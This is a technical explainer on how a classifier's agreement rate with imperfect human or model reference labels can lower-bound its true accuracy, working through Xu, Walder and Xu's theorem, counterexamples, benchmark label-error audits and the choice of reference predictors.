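# Lower-Bounding a Classifier's Accuracy When It Outperforms Its Human Labellers

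## Why human labels cannot score a model that is better than the labellers

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of moles into cancerous and harmless. Its developers score it on a test set of items that were not used in training and that people have labelled by hand. The score is the share of items on which the program's label matches the human label, and publications usually report it as the program's accuracy. This works while the labellers make far fewer mistakes than the program. When the program is right more often than the labellers, many of the mismatches are the labellers' mistakes, and the score no longer measures how often the program is right.

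*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that the rate at which a model agrees with imperfect labels is a lower bound on its accuracy, under a condition on how the model's mistakes overlap with those in the labels. Such a bound is needed because the ordinary score goes wrong in more than one way.

### The terms

Each mole is either cancerous or not, regardless of what anyone thinks. That fact is its true label, written Y, which Xu and colleagues call the oracle label. A biopsy might reveal it, but the evaluator has no biopsies. A predictor's true accuracy is the share of items on which it gives the true label. A model that classifies 970 of 1,000 moles correctly has a true accuracy of 97%, even if nobody knows which 970 they are.

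The evaluator has the model's label, M, and the label of a reference predictor, R, which is any second, imperfect source of labels, such as a dermatologist, a laboratory test or another model. The agreement rate, A, is the share of items on which M and R are the same. If the model and the dermatologist both answer "cancerous" on 150 of the 1,000 moles and both answer "harmless" on 726, then A is 87.6%. The evaluator can calculate A without knowing the true label, Y, which is why people so often use A in place of true accuracy. Xu and colleagues remark that many earlier applications and benchmarks confused the two.

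Two predictors are conditionally independent when, for a given true label, one predictor's mistakes carry no information about the other's. If the dermatologist misses 10% of cancerous moles and the model misses 3%, conditional independence means that the model also misses 3% of the cancers the dermatologist missed, so both miss 0.3% of all the cancers. If the model learned from the dermatologist, or if both tend to miss the same pale, unusual cancers, the share that both miss can be as high as 3%.

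The reference is often a panel vote, a single label that combines several people's labels, usually by majority. If three dermatologists are each right on 90% of moles and their errors are conditionally independent, their majority vote is right on 97.2% (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The average labeller, meaning a panel member picked at random, is still right on only 90%. All of the gain depends on the independence. If the three misread the same 10% of moles, their vote is also right on only 90%. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about crowdsourced image labels, where majority voting reduces random errors but not systematic bias.

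### How a model overtakes the people it learned from

As Xu and colleagues recount, Meehl (1954) found that simple linear models could outperform experts' informal predictions, and Goldberg (1970) found that even a model trained to mimic experts' judgements could outperform those experts.

A model trained on human labels can be more accurate than the labellers because training can average out their random errors. Suppose a training set holds 100 photographs of one recognisable kind of cancerous mole, and dermatologists randomly mislabelled ten of them as harmless. Nothing visible distinguishes those ten from the other 90, so the simple rule that best fits the labels is to call every such mole cancerous, which is correct for all 100.

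Now suppose the dermatologists mistake this kind of mole for harmless nine times in ten, because it lacks the dark pigment they look for. The best-fitting rule is then to call all of them harmless, so the classifier is wrong on all 100 moles, while the dermatologists were wrong on 90. Random errors average out, but the classifier learns systematic errors and slightly exaggerates them. Most real sets of labels contain both kinds of error, so a model can surpass its labellers overall while repeating their systematic errors.

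*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) lists five such mechanisms, starting with noise. Another is specialisation. If each radiologist labels the kind of scan she knows best, a model trained on all the scans can outperform any one of them across the whole range. Cunningham found little clear evidence at the time that imitators had surpassed humans, but pointed out that many benchmarks treat human labels as the truth, so nobody would notice if they had.

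### A worse model with a better score

In an invented example, a test set has 1,000 moles, and the human labels are right on 900 of them. One model has a true accuracy of 97%, and its errors are independent of the label errors and equally common on both classes. A second model is right wherever the labels are right but repeats 80 of the 100 label errors, so its true accuracy is 92%.

| | Independent model | Imitating model |
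|---|---|---|
| Right, among the 900 correctly labelled moles | 873 | 900 |
| Right, among the 100 wrongly labelled moles | 97 | 20 |
| True accuracy | 97.0% | 92.0% |
| Matches the label, among the 900 | 873 | 900 |
| Matches the label, among the 100 | 3 | 80 |
| Score against the labels | 87.6% | 98.0% |

The imitating model makes 80 mistakes and the other makes 30, yet the imitating model scores more than ten points higher. A larger test set would not help, since the same error rates on a million moles would give the same two scores. A perfect model would score 90%, the accuracy of the labels, so any model that scores higher must repeat some of the label errors.

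### Error rates in benchmarks now in use

RVL-CDIP, the standard test for programs that classify documents, consists of 400,000 scanned pages from litigation against American tobacco companies, in 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven students inspect every page over roughly two years, and estimated that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong. Of all the pages, 5.17% fit no category, 3.84% have a wrong label where a right one exists, and 1.49% fit two categories.

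The best reported score on this benchmark is 98.8%, from a system called LayoutLLM, which therefore disagreed with the labels on 480 of the 40,000 test pages. The review rejected 3,677 of the test labels outright, not counting pages that fit two categories, so LayoutLLM must have given the rejected label on at least 3,197 pages (3,677 − 480).

A classifier can be marked correct for repeating a labelling error because the same process produced the training and test labels, so both contain the same errors. Some pages in the collection are placeholders that read "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE", and most of these are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 placeholders in the test split as advertisements, and 43 of those 54 answers counted as correct.

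A reversal like the one in the table above happened here with real models. LayoutLMv3, a neural network that reads both the text and the image of a page, gave the original label on 75.8% of the 1,166 test pages whose label the review changed, and the corrected label on 15.7%. A much simpler linear classifier, which uses weighted word counts and ready-made image features, gave the corrected label on about a third of them, an estimate based on its accuracy with and without those pages. LayoutLMv3 led by 94.8% to 93.1% against the original labels, but the linear classifier led by 94.8% to 94.6% against the corrected ones, with no change to either model. The disappearance of LayoutLMv3's 1.7-point lead is a firmer result than the linear classifier's 0.2-point lead, which is weak evidence that the linear classifier is better because the corrected test set leaves out 3,553 pages with no single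 settled label and the linear classifier's figure comes from one training run.

ImageNet, the most widely used collection of labelled photographs, has a similar error rate. Volkov and colleagues relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. Models trained on ImageNet have clearly corrected many of these errors. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and collected the 1,892 images whose labels none of them predicted. Among the images with a settled relabelling, the original label was wrong in 61%.

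*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models on 625 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. EVA-02 came first against the original labels, but twelfth on the images whose only valid label differs from the original one, where it was right 26.8% of the time. It still came first on the full relabelled set, so on ImageNet label errors distort the gaps between models more than they change which model ranks first.

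Mistakes in an answer key can also lower a model's score when the model has had no chance to learn them. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check the answer keys of six physics benchmarks. These benchmarks ask for worked answers rather than class labels, but the problem is the same. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the audit.

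The rise from 47.3% to 78.7% came almost entirely from removing flawed questions, which shrank the question set from 202 to 116. GPT-5.6-Sol's average number of accepted answers barely changed, from about 96 to about 91. The audit of this benchmark covered only questions on which the grader had rejected every attempt by the model, so it would have missed any question on which the model had matched a wrong key. The 47.3% was surely too low, and the 78.7% may be somewhat too high.

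Such errors also last, because developers freeze a benchmark's labels at release and reuse them in later benchmarks. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) points this out for tests of language models.

### Agreement between labellers is not a ceiling

A model can agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two labellers are each right on 90% of moles, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 81% + 1% = 82% of the time. A model with 100% accuracy agrees with each of them 90% of the time, because only that labeller's errors can cause a disagreement. Many researchers wrongly believe that a model cannot exceed the agreement between labellers, and so that noisy labels limit its performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) traced this claim through medical and computing journals and university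 lectures in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

Richie and colleagues checked this by simulation. Two artificial labellers assigned items to one of two classes at random, with a probability that rose with a single measured quantity. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, a standard statistical model (logistic regression) learned from the combined labels, and then both labellers and the model classified 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions the labellers matched each other with an average F1 of 0.58, and the model matched them with an average of 0.67. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines two things: how many of the positive calls are correct, and how many of the positives the caller finds.)

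When the two labellers were then made to differ in how readily they called an item positive, the model's advantage grew, because its threshold fell between theirs and was closer to each of them than they were to each other.

In Richie and colleagues' second experiment, labeller agreement was higher than the model's performance in 8 of the 54 settings. In all eight, the model lacked a variable that the labellers were using, and in seven its predictions were also deliberately noisy. The researchers think this explains much of the belief's appeal, because for decades language models lacked most of what their labellers knew. The models therefore did fall short, and by the widest margin on the tasks where people disagreed most. Even so, in 2017 Boguslav and Cohen found 20 real counterexamples across six papers.

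The results of the RVL-CDIP audit show that a model can be correct more often than the labels it is scored against, although Larson and Leach write in the audit that this is impossible. Of the 36,446 test pages with a settled label, the original labels are right on 35,280, or 96.8%. LayoutLMv3, after they retrained it on corrected labels, is right on 97.5% of the same pages. The model was trained on better labels than the originals, but scoring it against the originals would still hide the fact that it is right more often than they are.

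The evaluator's score may therefore be higher or lower than the model's true accuracy. Formulas that correct the score for a known rate of label errors require knowing how the model's mistakes relate to the labellers', which is uncertain. The evaluator can still compute a provable lower bound on the true accuracy using only the labels they can see.

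## The lower bound and the condition it rests on

The agreement rate is a lower bound on a model's true accuracy if the model corrects the reference predictor's errors at least as often as it repeats them. Xu and colleagues prove this as Theorem 3 of their paper. In symbols:

If P(M = Y | R ≠ Y) ≥ P(M = R | R ≠ Y), then P(M = R) ≤ P(M = Y).

P stands for the share of items for which the statement in brackets is true, and the vertical bar means "among the items for which". If the reference is a dermatologist, P(M = Y | R ≠ Y) is the share of the items she gets wrong that the model gets right, and P(M = R | R ≠ Y) is the share on which the model repeats her mistake. P(M = R) is the agreement rate, A, and P(M = Y) is the model's true accuracy. Xu and colleagues word the condition slightly differently, and the two versions are equivalent with two classes but not with three or more.

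Unlike A, the condition involves the true label, so nobody can confirm it from M and R alone.

### The proof

The proof starts by splitting the agreements into those on items the reference got wrong and those on items it got right:

P(M = R) = P(M = R | R ≠ Y) × P(R ≠ Y) + P(M = R | R = Y) × P(R = Y)

This is true of any two predictors. In the earlier example with 1,000 moles, the human labels were wrong on 100, and the model with independent errors matched 3 of those labels and 873 of the other 900. So A = 0.03 × 0.1 + 0.97 × 0.9 = 0.876.

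The second step replaces P(M = R | R ≠ Y), the share of the reference's errors that the model repeats, with P(M = Y | R ≠ Y), the share that the model corrects. Under the condition, the share corrected is at least as large as the share repeated, so the total stays the same or grows. In the example, replacing 0.03 with 0.97 raises the total from 0.876 to 0.97.

The third step concerns the items the reference got right. On those items the reference's label is the true label, so the model is right exactly when it matches the reference. Therefore, P(M = R | R = Y) equals P(M = Y | R = Y).

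The remaining terms are the model's accuracy on the items the reference labels incorrectly and its accuracy on all other items, each weighted by how common those items are. Their sum is the true accuracy, P(M = Y), which is 97% in the example. The total started at A and never fell, so A is at most the true accuracy.

Only the second step requires an assumption. The proof does not depend on how accurate either predictor is or on how the model learned, so R can come from one person, a panel vote, a laboratory test or another model.

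### The exact gap between agreement and accuracy

The theorem gives an inequality, but counting the possible outcomes gives an equation. Each item has five possible outcomes, shown here with the two invented models from the mole example.

| Reference | Model | Counts towards A | Counts towards true accuracy | Independent model | Imitating model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | Yes | 873 | 900 |
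| Right | Wrong | No | No | 27 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right (corrected error) | No | Yes | 97 | 20 |
| Wrong | Same wrong label (shared error) | Yes | No | 3 | 80 |
| Wrong | Different wrong label | No | No | 0 | 0 |

Both measures include the items that both predictors get right. Apart from those, the true accuracy includes only the corrected errors and A includes only the shared errors. Writing c for the corrected errors and s for the shared errors, each as a share of all items:

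True accuracy = A + c − s

For the independent model this is 87.6% + 9.7% − 0.3% = 97.0%, and for the imitating model it is 98.0% + 2.0% − 8.0% = 92.0%.

Therefore, A is a lower bound exactly when c ≥ s. Xu and colleagues prove that their condition is sufficient, and the equation shows that it is also necessary, so it cannot be weakened. If the model shares more errors than it corrects, A overstates the model's accuracy by s − c.

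Xu and colleagues point out that their assumptions concern all the items taken together and need not hold for each one. The bound can therefore hold for a whole test set but fail on part of it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 moles were photographed with an older camera, and the labels are wrong on 20 of these and on 80 of the rest. A model corrects 70 of the 80 errors but only 4 of the 20. Overall it corrects 74 errors and repeats 26, so the bound holds. On the older camera's photographs, it repeats 16 of the 20 errors. If it is right on the other 180, it agrees with the labels on 98% of these photographs but is right on only 92%, so the bound fails there. A hospital that still uses the older camera could not rely on the overall bound.

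### Two classes

With two classes, each item has only one wrong label, so the model either corrects any given reference error or shares it. The condition c ≥ s then means that the model is right on at least half of the items the reference gets wrong.

Xu and colleagues give a worked example in an appendix. The reference is right on 70% of items. The model is right on 80% of those and on 60% of the rest, so its true accuracy is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 74%. The two agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68% of items. This is a valid lower bound on the model's accuracy because the model is right on more than half of the items the reference gets wrong. The 68% is also a lower bound on the reference's own accuracy of 70%, because the reference is right on 54% of the model's errors, which is also more than half. The theorem gives both bounds, each under its own condition.

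They expect a model that does better than random guessing to be right on at least half of the cases the reference labels get wrong. High overall accuracy does not guarantee this. The imitating model is right on 92% of all moles but on only 20 of the 100 that the dermatologists mislabelled, which is below half.

### Three or more classes

With more than two classes, the model can also differ from a wrong reference label by giving another wrong label. It might be right on 40% of the reference's errors, repeat 30%, and give a different wrong label on the remaining 30%. The bound holds because the model corrects more errors than it repeats, even though it is right on fewer than half. Being right on at least half is enough with any number of classes, because the model then cannot repeat more errors than it corrects.

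The wording of the theorem can be misread. In the 2021 preprint, Xu and colleagues assume that, on the items the reference gets wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as "any incorrect label". The version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023 has "any single incorrect label". Adding "single" rules out the misreading that the true label must be as common as all the wrong labels combined. But it makes another more likely, in which a reader picks one wrong class, keeps it fixed, and compares how often the model gives that class with how often it gives the true one. The explanation added in the 2023 version, which uses the phrase "any other specific label", is also most naturally read this way. Under this reading, the condition does not guarantee the bound.

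As a counterexample, suppose a test set has 3,000 skin lesions, 600 of each of five kinds, and the reference labels 80% of them correctly. Of the 600 lesions of kind 1, it labels 480 correctly and mislabels 120, 30 as each of the other four kinds. The model is right on 95% of the 480, or 456. Of the 120 that the reference mislabels, the model labels 30% correctly, gives 50% the same wrong label as the reference, and gives 20% a different wrong label. The table shows the model's labels for those 120 lesions, with the errors it shares with the reference in bold.

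| Reference's label | Model: kind 1 (true) | Model: kind 2 | Model: kind 3 | Model: kind 4 | Model: kind 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 2 (30 lesions) | 9 | **15** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Kind 3 (30 lesions) | 9 | 2 | **15** | 2 | 2 |
| Kind 4 (30 lesions) | 9 | 2 | 2 | **15** | 2 |
| Kind 5 (30 lesions) | 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **15** |
| Total | 36 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The model gives the true label 36 times and each wrong label 21 times, so the fixed-class condition holds. But it repeats the reference's error 60 times, 15 for each of the four wrong classes. The model is right on 456 + 36 = 492 of the 600 lesions, or 82%, and agrees with the reference on 456 + 60 = 516, or 86%. If the other four kinds follow the same pattern, these percentages hold for the whole test set, and the supposed lower bound is four points above the model's true accuracy.

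The second step of Xu and colleagues' proof requires the "incorrect label" in the condition to vary from item to item. That step replaces the share of errors the model repeats, and the repeated label is whatever wrong label the reference gave on that item, which is kind 2 for some lesions and kind 5 for others. Under this reading, the comparison is between 36 and 60, so the condition fails and the theorem gives no guarantee for this model. The proof is correct under this reading and is the same in both versions of the paper. With two classes, each item has only one wrong label, so the two readings are equivalent.

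In the counterexample, the model and the reference choose the same wrong label in 60 of the 84 cases where both are wrong, or 71%. If the model picked among the four wrong kinds at random, they would match in 25% of these cases. Overlap this large is realistic between language models, though people and models may overlap less. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a multiple-choice question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), one pair of models from different companies gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, compared with the third expected from random choices.

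Xu and colleagues call their assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it. A program that guesses evenly among five classes does satisfy it, since it corrects a fifth of the reference's errors and repeats another fifth, so c = s. Its agreement rate and accuracy are both 20%. But this is weak support for assuming the same of a trained model. Random guesses are unrelated to the reference's mistakes, whereas a model trained on human labels may have learned those mistakes. The condition depends on how the errors overlap and very little on accuracy, which is why the random guesser meets it with 20% accuracy and the model in the counterexample fails it with 82%.

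### Why the bound is loose

A model agrees with the reference either when both are right or when the model repeats the reference's error. They cannot both be right more often than the reference is right, so the agreement rate A cannot exceed the reference's accuracy plus s, the rate of repeated errors. A perfect model repeats no errors, so comparing it with a dermatologist who is right on 90% of moles can show only that its accuracy is at least 90%, however many moles they both label.

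This is the real ceiling on a model's score. Richie and colleagues showed that the agreement between labellers is not a ceiling, and confusing the two can waste effort. They describe how, in 2015, Hill and colleagues collected SimLex-999, a new set of human ratings of word similarity, partly because automatic methods had reached the level of agreement between raters on the older sets. Hill and colleagues took this to mean that the older sets could no longer guide improvement. If the agreement between raters was not the limit, there was less need for the new set.

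A valid bound can exceed the reference's accuracy by at most half the reference's error rate. The corrected and shared errors together cannot exceed that error rate, so if c ≥ s, the shared errors make up at most half of it. With a reference that is right 90% of the time, a valid A is therefore at most 95%. The imitating model's score of 98% is above this limit, so an evaluator who knew that the labels were 90% accurate could tell from the score alone that the condition fails. LayoutLLM's few disagreements with the RVL-CDIP labels suggest that the condition fails there too, because LayoutLLM corrected at most 480 of the 1,166 test labels that the audit replaced and repeated at least 686.

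This makes high scores hard to interpret. We can certify 94% accuracy with a 90% accurate reference only if the model repeats the reference's errors on at least 4% of all items and corrects them on at least another 4%. The reference is wrong on 10% of items, so this leaves at most 2%.

Xu and colleagues use a panel vote as the reference because, they note, a more accurate reference gives a tighter bound. More exactly, it lowers the maximum gap between true accuracy and A. That gap is c − s, which is at most the reference's error rate, so it can reach 20 points with an 80% accurate reference but only 5 points with a 95% accurate one. In a particular case, the less accurate reference may still give a tighter bound. For example, if a model corrects half of the 80% reference's errors and repeats the other half, the gap is zero.

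The same limit applies when the condition fails, because A can overstate the true accuracy by at most the reference's error rate. An evaluator who knows that the labels are at least 90% accurate can subtract ten points from A to get a lower bound that needs no assumption about shared errors. For the imitating model this gives 88%, which is below its true accuracy of 92%. But the evaluator has to know how accurate the labels are.

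An unreliable reference also hides differences between predictors. At the extreme, if the reference labels are coin flips between two classes, every model agrees with them about half the time. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a milder version of this with chest X-rays. Five radiologists labelled each image for 12 kinds of finding, and the majority label served as the reference for three other radiologists and three AI models. The three radiologists matched the majority label about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only about 63% when the five split three to two.

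For one kind of finding, medical devices visible in the image, the radiologists' F1 was 0.98 on the unanimous cases, and two of the models scored more than 22 points lower. On the split cases, the radiologists' F1 fell to 0.72, and the models scored slightly higher, at about 0.76. Split cases are harder for everyone, so we can't tell from the drop how often the majority label was wrong. But a low A can clearly be due to the reference as much as to the model.

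Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement among the labellers. The lower bound can be reported this way too, because the equation holds for any subset of items. If unanimous labels are more often right, the bound can be off by less on those items. The evaluator still has to assume that c ≥ s for them, and the errors in unanimous labels may be the ones that everyone makes, including the model.

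### What this changes about benchmark scores

Xu and colleagues point out that a benchmark's ordinary accuracy score is a special case of their lower bound, in which the reference is usually a panel vote. One of their examples is SNLI, a benchmark of 10,000 test items in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Five people labelled each item, and the majority label became the reference answer. The language model SemBERT had a published score of 91.9%, which Xu and colleagues used unchanged as a lower bound on its true accuracy.

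SemBERT's score is usually taken to mean that it is right on 91.9% of the items, which assumes that the labels are all correct or that the corrected and shared errors happen to cancel out. If SemBERT corrects at least as many label errors as it repeats, then it is right on at least 91.9% of the items, apart from sampling error. This condition is a weaker assumption than perfect labels. It holds when the labels are perfect, because c and s are then both zero, and it can still hold when some labels are wrong. It can also be false, and publishing a score without mentioning the condition hides that possibility.

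If the condition holds, SemBERT's score of 91.9% is a lower bound on its accuracy, so its true error rate is at most 8.1%. A developer cannot rank models by their lower bounds, because the less accurate model can have the higher bound even when both bounds are valid. In the mole example, suppose a model is right on the 900 correctly labelled moles, corrects 50 of the label errors and repeats the other 50. Its score and its true accuracy are both 95%, while a perfect model scores 90%. The same reversal can happen between two versions of one model, so a rising score does not prove that accuracy is rising.

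The theorem also requires each item to have exactly one true label. Xu and colleagues suggest splitting tasks that allow several correct labels into separate yes-or-no questions, each with its own agreement rate and condition.

For some tasks it is less clear that a true label exists apart from people's opinions. When the question is subjective, Elangovan and colleagues define the correct answer as the majority label. If the correct answer is whatever this particular panel decided, then R always equals Y and the ordinary score is the accuracy. But the correct answer might instead be what most readers would say, for instance about whether a film review is positive. A panel of three readers can then get it wrong by chance, and the lower bound applies as it does to moles. An evaluator has to choose between these definitions before they can tell whether the score is an accuracy or a lower bound.

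## Choosing the reference predictor

A good reference predictor is accurate, which keeps the lower bound tight, and its errors differ enough from the model's for the bound to be valid. Evaluators often have to give up some of one property to get more of the other.

Suppose a model is right on 96% of moles. One possible reference is a newer model trained on the same photographs, which is right on 95%. The model under test corrects 40% of the newer model's errors (2% of moles) and repeats the other 60% (3% of moles). A is therefore 96 − 2 + 3 = 97%, which is one point above the true accuracy and so not a valid lower bound. Another possible reference is a laboratory test that is right on only 85% of moles but whose errors are unrelated to the model's. With this reference, A is 82.2%, a valid lower bound but almost 14 points below the true accuracy.

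A more accurate reference calls for more care about shared errors. A model that is wrong on 4% of items can repeat the reference's errors on at most 4% of items, so if the reference is wrong on 8% or more, the model must correct at least as many of those errors as it repeats. The condition can fail only when the reference's error rate is less than twice the model's. This doesn't help to certify anything, since an evaluator who knew that the model made half as many errors as the reference would already know more than they could learn from A.

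With two classes, A can vary widely depending only on how much the two predictors' errors overlap. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* (2017) proves that two predictors with error rates a and b can disagree on any share of items from |a − b| to a + b. Disagreement is lowest when the worse predictor makes all of the better one's errors, and highest when they share no errors. In the earlier mole example, the imitating model was wrong on 8% of moles and the labels on 10%, so A could have been anything from 82% to 98%.

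### When the errors are independent

Suppose there are two classes, the reference is right on a share r of items and the model on a share m, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right, which happens on r × m of the items, and when both are wrong, on (1 − r) × (1 − m). Subtracting this total from m gives:

True accuracy − A = (1 − r) × (2m − 1)

For the independent model in the mole example, the gap between its 97% accuracy and the 87.6% bound is 0.1 × 0.94, or 9.4 points. The gap is positive whenever m is above 50%, so the bound only requires the model to be better than chance, even if the reference is very poor. With a 60% accurate reference, the same model's bound is 59.4%, which is valid but nearly useless. With more than two classes, the gap is at least as large, because two wrong labels no longer have to match.

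The formula assumes that each predictor is equally accurate on both classes. If that isn't true, a model that is right on most items can still fail the condition, even when the errors are conditionally independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 moles are cancerous, and both predictors recognise every harmless one. The reference finds 50 of the cancers. The model finds 30, half of them among the 50 that the reference found and half among the 50 that it missed. The errors are conditionally independent and the model is right on 93% of the moles, but it repeats 35 of the reference's errors and corrects only 15, so A is 95%, which is higher than the model's accuracy. When nearly all of a reference's errors are missed cases, as often happens with rare diseases, the model has to find at least half of the cases that the reference misses to meet the condition.

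### Separate views of the same item

The theory of co-training, a way of learning from mostly unlabelled data, addresses a version of this problem. Balcan, Blum and Yang illustrate co-training with web pages in *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004). One classifier uses the text of a page, and another uses only the links that point to it. If a link contains the words "my advisor", the page is probably a lecturer's home page, so the link classifier can label it as an example for the text classifier to learn from. The text classifier also labels examples for the link classifier, so the method needs little human labelling.

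For this to work, agreement between the classifiers has to be evidence that they are right. An evaluator needs the same condition, because a model's error rate is at most its rate of disagreement with the reference exactly when its accuracy is at least its rate of agreement, A.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved such a result for any number of classes. They assume that the two views are conditionally independent, so that once we know a page's true class, knowing its text doesn't help predict its links. If a text classifier and a link classifier largely agree on a large unlabelled sample, their disagreements give a good estimate of the text classifier's error rate on each class. The estimate is the share of the pages put in that class by the link classifier that the text classifier puts elsewhere. This works because the two classifiers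 have only the true class in common, so their agreement must come from it.

The central step of the proof starts with the moles that the reference calls cancerous, some of which are truly cancerous and some truly harmless. Suppose the model agrees with the reference on more than half of them. Because of independence, within each true class the model says "cancerous" equally often whatever the reference says. The model's rate of saying "cancerous" on these moles is therefore an average of its rates for the two true classes, so it must call more than half of at least one class cancerous. If the model also agrees with the reference on more than half of the moles that the reference calls harmless, the same argument shows that it calls more than half of some true class harmless. This must be the other class, because the model can't give each label to more than half of the same class.

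This matches each label to a true class but might match them the wrong way round. Two predictors that both swap "cancerous" and "harmless" agree perfectly and are always wrong. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that no amount of unlabelled data can rule this out, and use a few labelled items to determine which matching is correct.

Evaluators can also use this argument as a partial check. If the errors are conditionally independent, the labels are not swapped, and the model repeats each of the reference's labels more than half the time, then the model is right on more than half of each true class. It therefore corrects more than half of the reference's errors, and A is a lower bound. In the example with 100 cancers, the model agrees with only 15 of the reference's 50 "cancerous" labels. The evaluator can see this without knowing the true labels, and so should not trust the 95%.

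The theorem allows a classifier to abstain, and defines its error rate over only the items it labels. An evaluator can likewise let a dermatologist skip the moles she cannot judge, but the bound then applies only to the moles she labels.

Full independence is a lot to ask, and Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, worked with a weaker condition called weak dependence. As Balcan and colleagues restate it, for any set S₁ of cancers picked out by one view and any set S₂ picked out by the other:

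P(S₂ | S₁) ≥ α × P(S₂), for some α greater than zero

Let S₁ be the cancers that the reference misses and S₂ the cancers that the model finds. If the model finds 97% of all cancers and α is 0.6, it must find at least 58.2% of those the reference misses. If the same holds for harmless moles, the model corrects more than half of the reference's errors and the bound is valid. If α is 0.5, the guaranteed share is only 48.5%, which is less than half. Weak dependence allows any positive α, but the bound requires an α of at least about 0.52 for this model, so weak dependence alone does not make A a lower bound.

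Balcan and colleagues relax the assumption further for co-training, to a condition they call expansion. Roughly, it requires a steady supply of items on which one classifier is confident and the other is not, so that the confident one's labels can still improve the other. Two classifiers can satisfy this condition while sharing most of their errors, so it doesn't help with the lower bound.

A dermatologist and an image classifier look at the same photograph, so they do not have separate views in this sense. Both are more likely to be wrong if the photograph is blurred or the cancer is pale and small. Dasgupta and colleagues give a more plausible case from language, where a phrase and the words around it are roughly independent once we know the type of phrase, such as the name of a person or of a company. We could then use a reference that reads only the surrounding words to test a model that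 reads only the phrase.

### Experts, other models and measurements

A single expert is usually the cheapest reference and often the least accurate. Many of her errors are lapses of attention or odd personal judgements. Training on many people's labels averages out most errors of this kind, so the model can correct hers. The expert should not have supplied any of the training labels, because the model may then have learned her habits.

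Another model can be much more accurate than one expert, but it may have learned from the same labels as the model under test, including the wrong ones. Using a model from a different company does little to prevent this, as the overlap between language models in the previous section shows. The evaluator should look for a model trained on different labels and preferably on different inputs, such as patients' records instead of photographs.

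Neither model should have learned from the other's output. *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms* explains that when two classifiers keep labelling items for each other, they grow more alike until their disagreement is close to zero, while their accuracy stops improving and can get worse. In experiments on four data sets, disagreement generally fell or levelled off after the first few rounds. A high value of A between two such models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

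A physical measurement or a later outcome is the best candidate when one exists. A biopsy can fail because the surgeon cut in the wrong place or the laboratory mixed up two samples, and a classifier cannot learn those errors from a photograph. A label such as "no cancer diagnosed within five years" is less safe because it is wrong for slow-growing cancers, which may also be the ones that look harmless in a photograph.

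Measurements also tend to cover only some items. Doctors biopsy moles that worry them, so the agreement rate on biopsied moles gives a bound for suspicious moles only. If doctors used the model's output to decide which moles to biopsy, the sample leaves out many of the cancers the model classified as harmless.

An evaluator with several references can calculate A for each on the same items. The lowest value is a valid bound if at least one of the references meets the condition, even if the evaluator does not know which one. The highest value would give the tightest bound, but using it is unsafe because shared errors raise A.

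### Panels, and the errors that voting leaves behind

If panel members are each right on 80% of items and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right on 89.6% and a majority vote of nine on 98.0%. Dorner and Hardt (2024) note in *Don't Label Twice* that these figures are a best case. If the members are right more often than not on every item but find some items harder than others, voting improves accuracy less than their average accuracy suggests.

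Most panels probably make both independent and shared errors. Suppose one item in ten misleads everyone, and each member is independently right on 88.9% of the others, and so on 80% overall. The panel's vote can't be more than 90% accurate, however large the panel is. The last column of the table adds a model that is misled by the same items and right on all the others, so its true accuracy is 90%.

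| Panel size | Vote accuracy, all errors independent | Vote accuracy, 10% of items mislead everyone | A for the misled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 96.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 99.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% | 99.9% |

With one labeller, the model corrects as many errors as it repeats, so A equals the model's true accuracy. Adding labellers to the panel removes the random errors, which the model was correcting, but leaves the errors on misleading items, which the model repeats. With nine labellers, the panel is almost ten points more accurate than one labeller, but A overstates the model's accuracy by almost ten points.

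If the items mislead the model at most half the time, the bound holds for a panel of any size, and enlarging the panel tightens it. Whether to enlarge the panel therefore depends on how much of the panel's shared error the model has learned.

Xu and colleagues tested larger panels on images for which they knew the true answer. Each image contained 20 to 40 coloured shapes, and the task was to name the most common colour or the most common shape. Ten online workers labelled 100 images for each task. On average, they answered about 84% of the colour questions and 54% of the shape questions correctly. As Xu and colleagues added workers to the vote, the lower bound generally rose towards each model's true accuracy and never exceeded it.

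That is encouraging, but these models had little opportunity to learn the workers' mistakes. They were object detectors that located the shapes in an image, and the researchers then counted the detections. A worker who misjudges a crowded picture at a glance makes a different kind of error from a detector that misses a hexagon. A classifier trained on human labels is a harder case because it can learn the labellers' mistakes.

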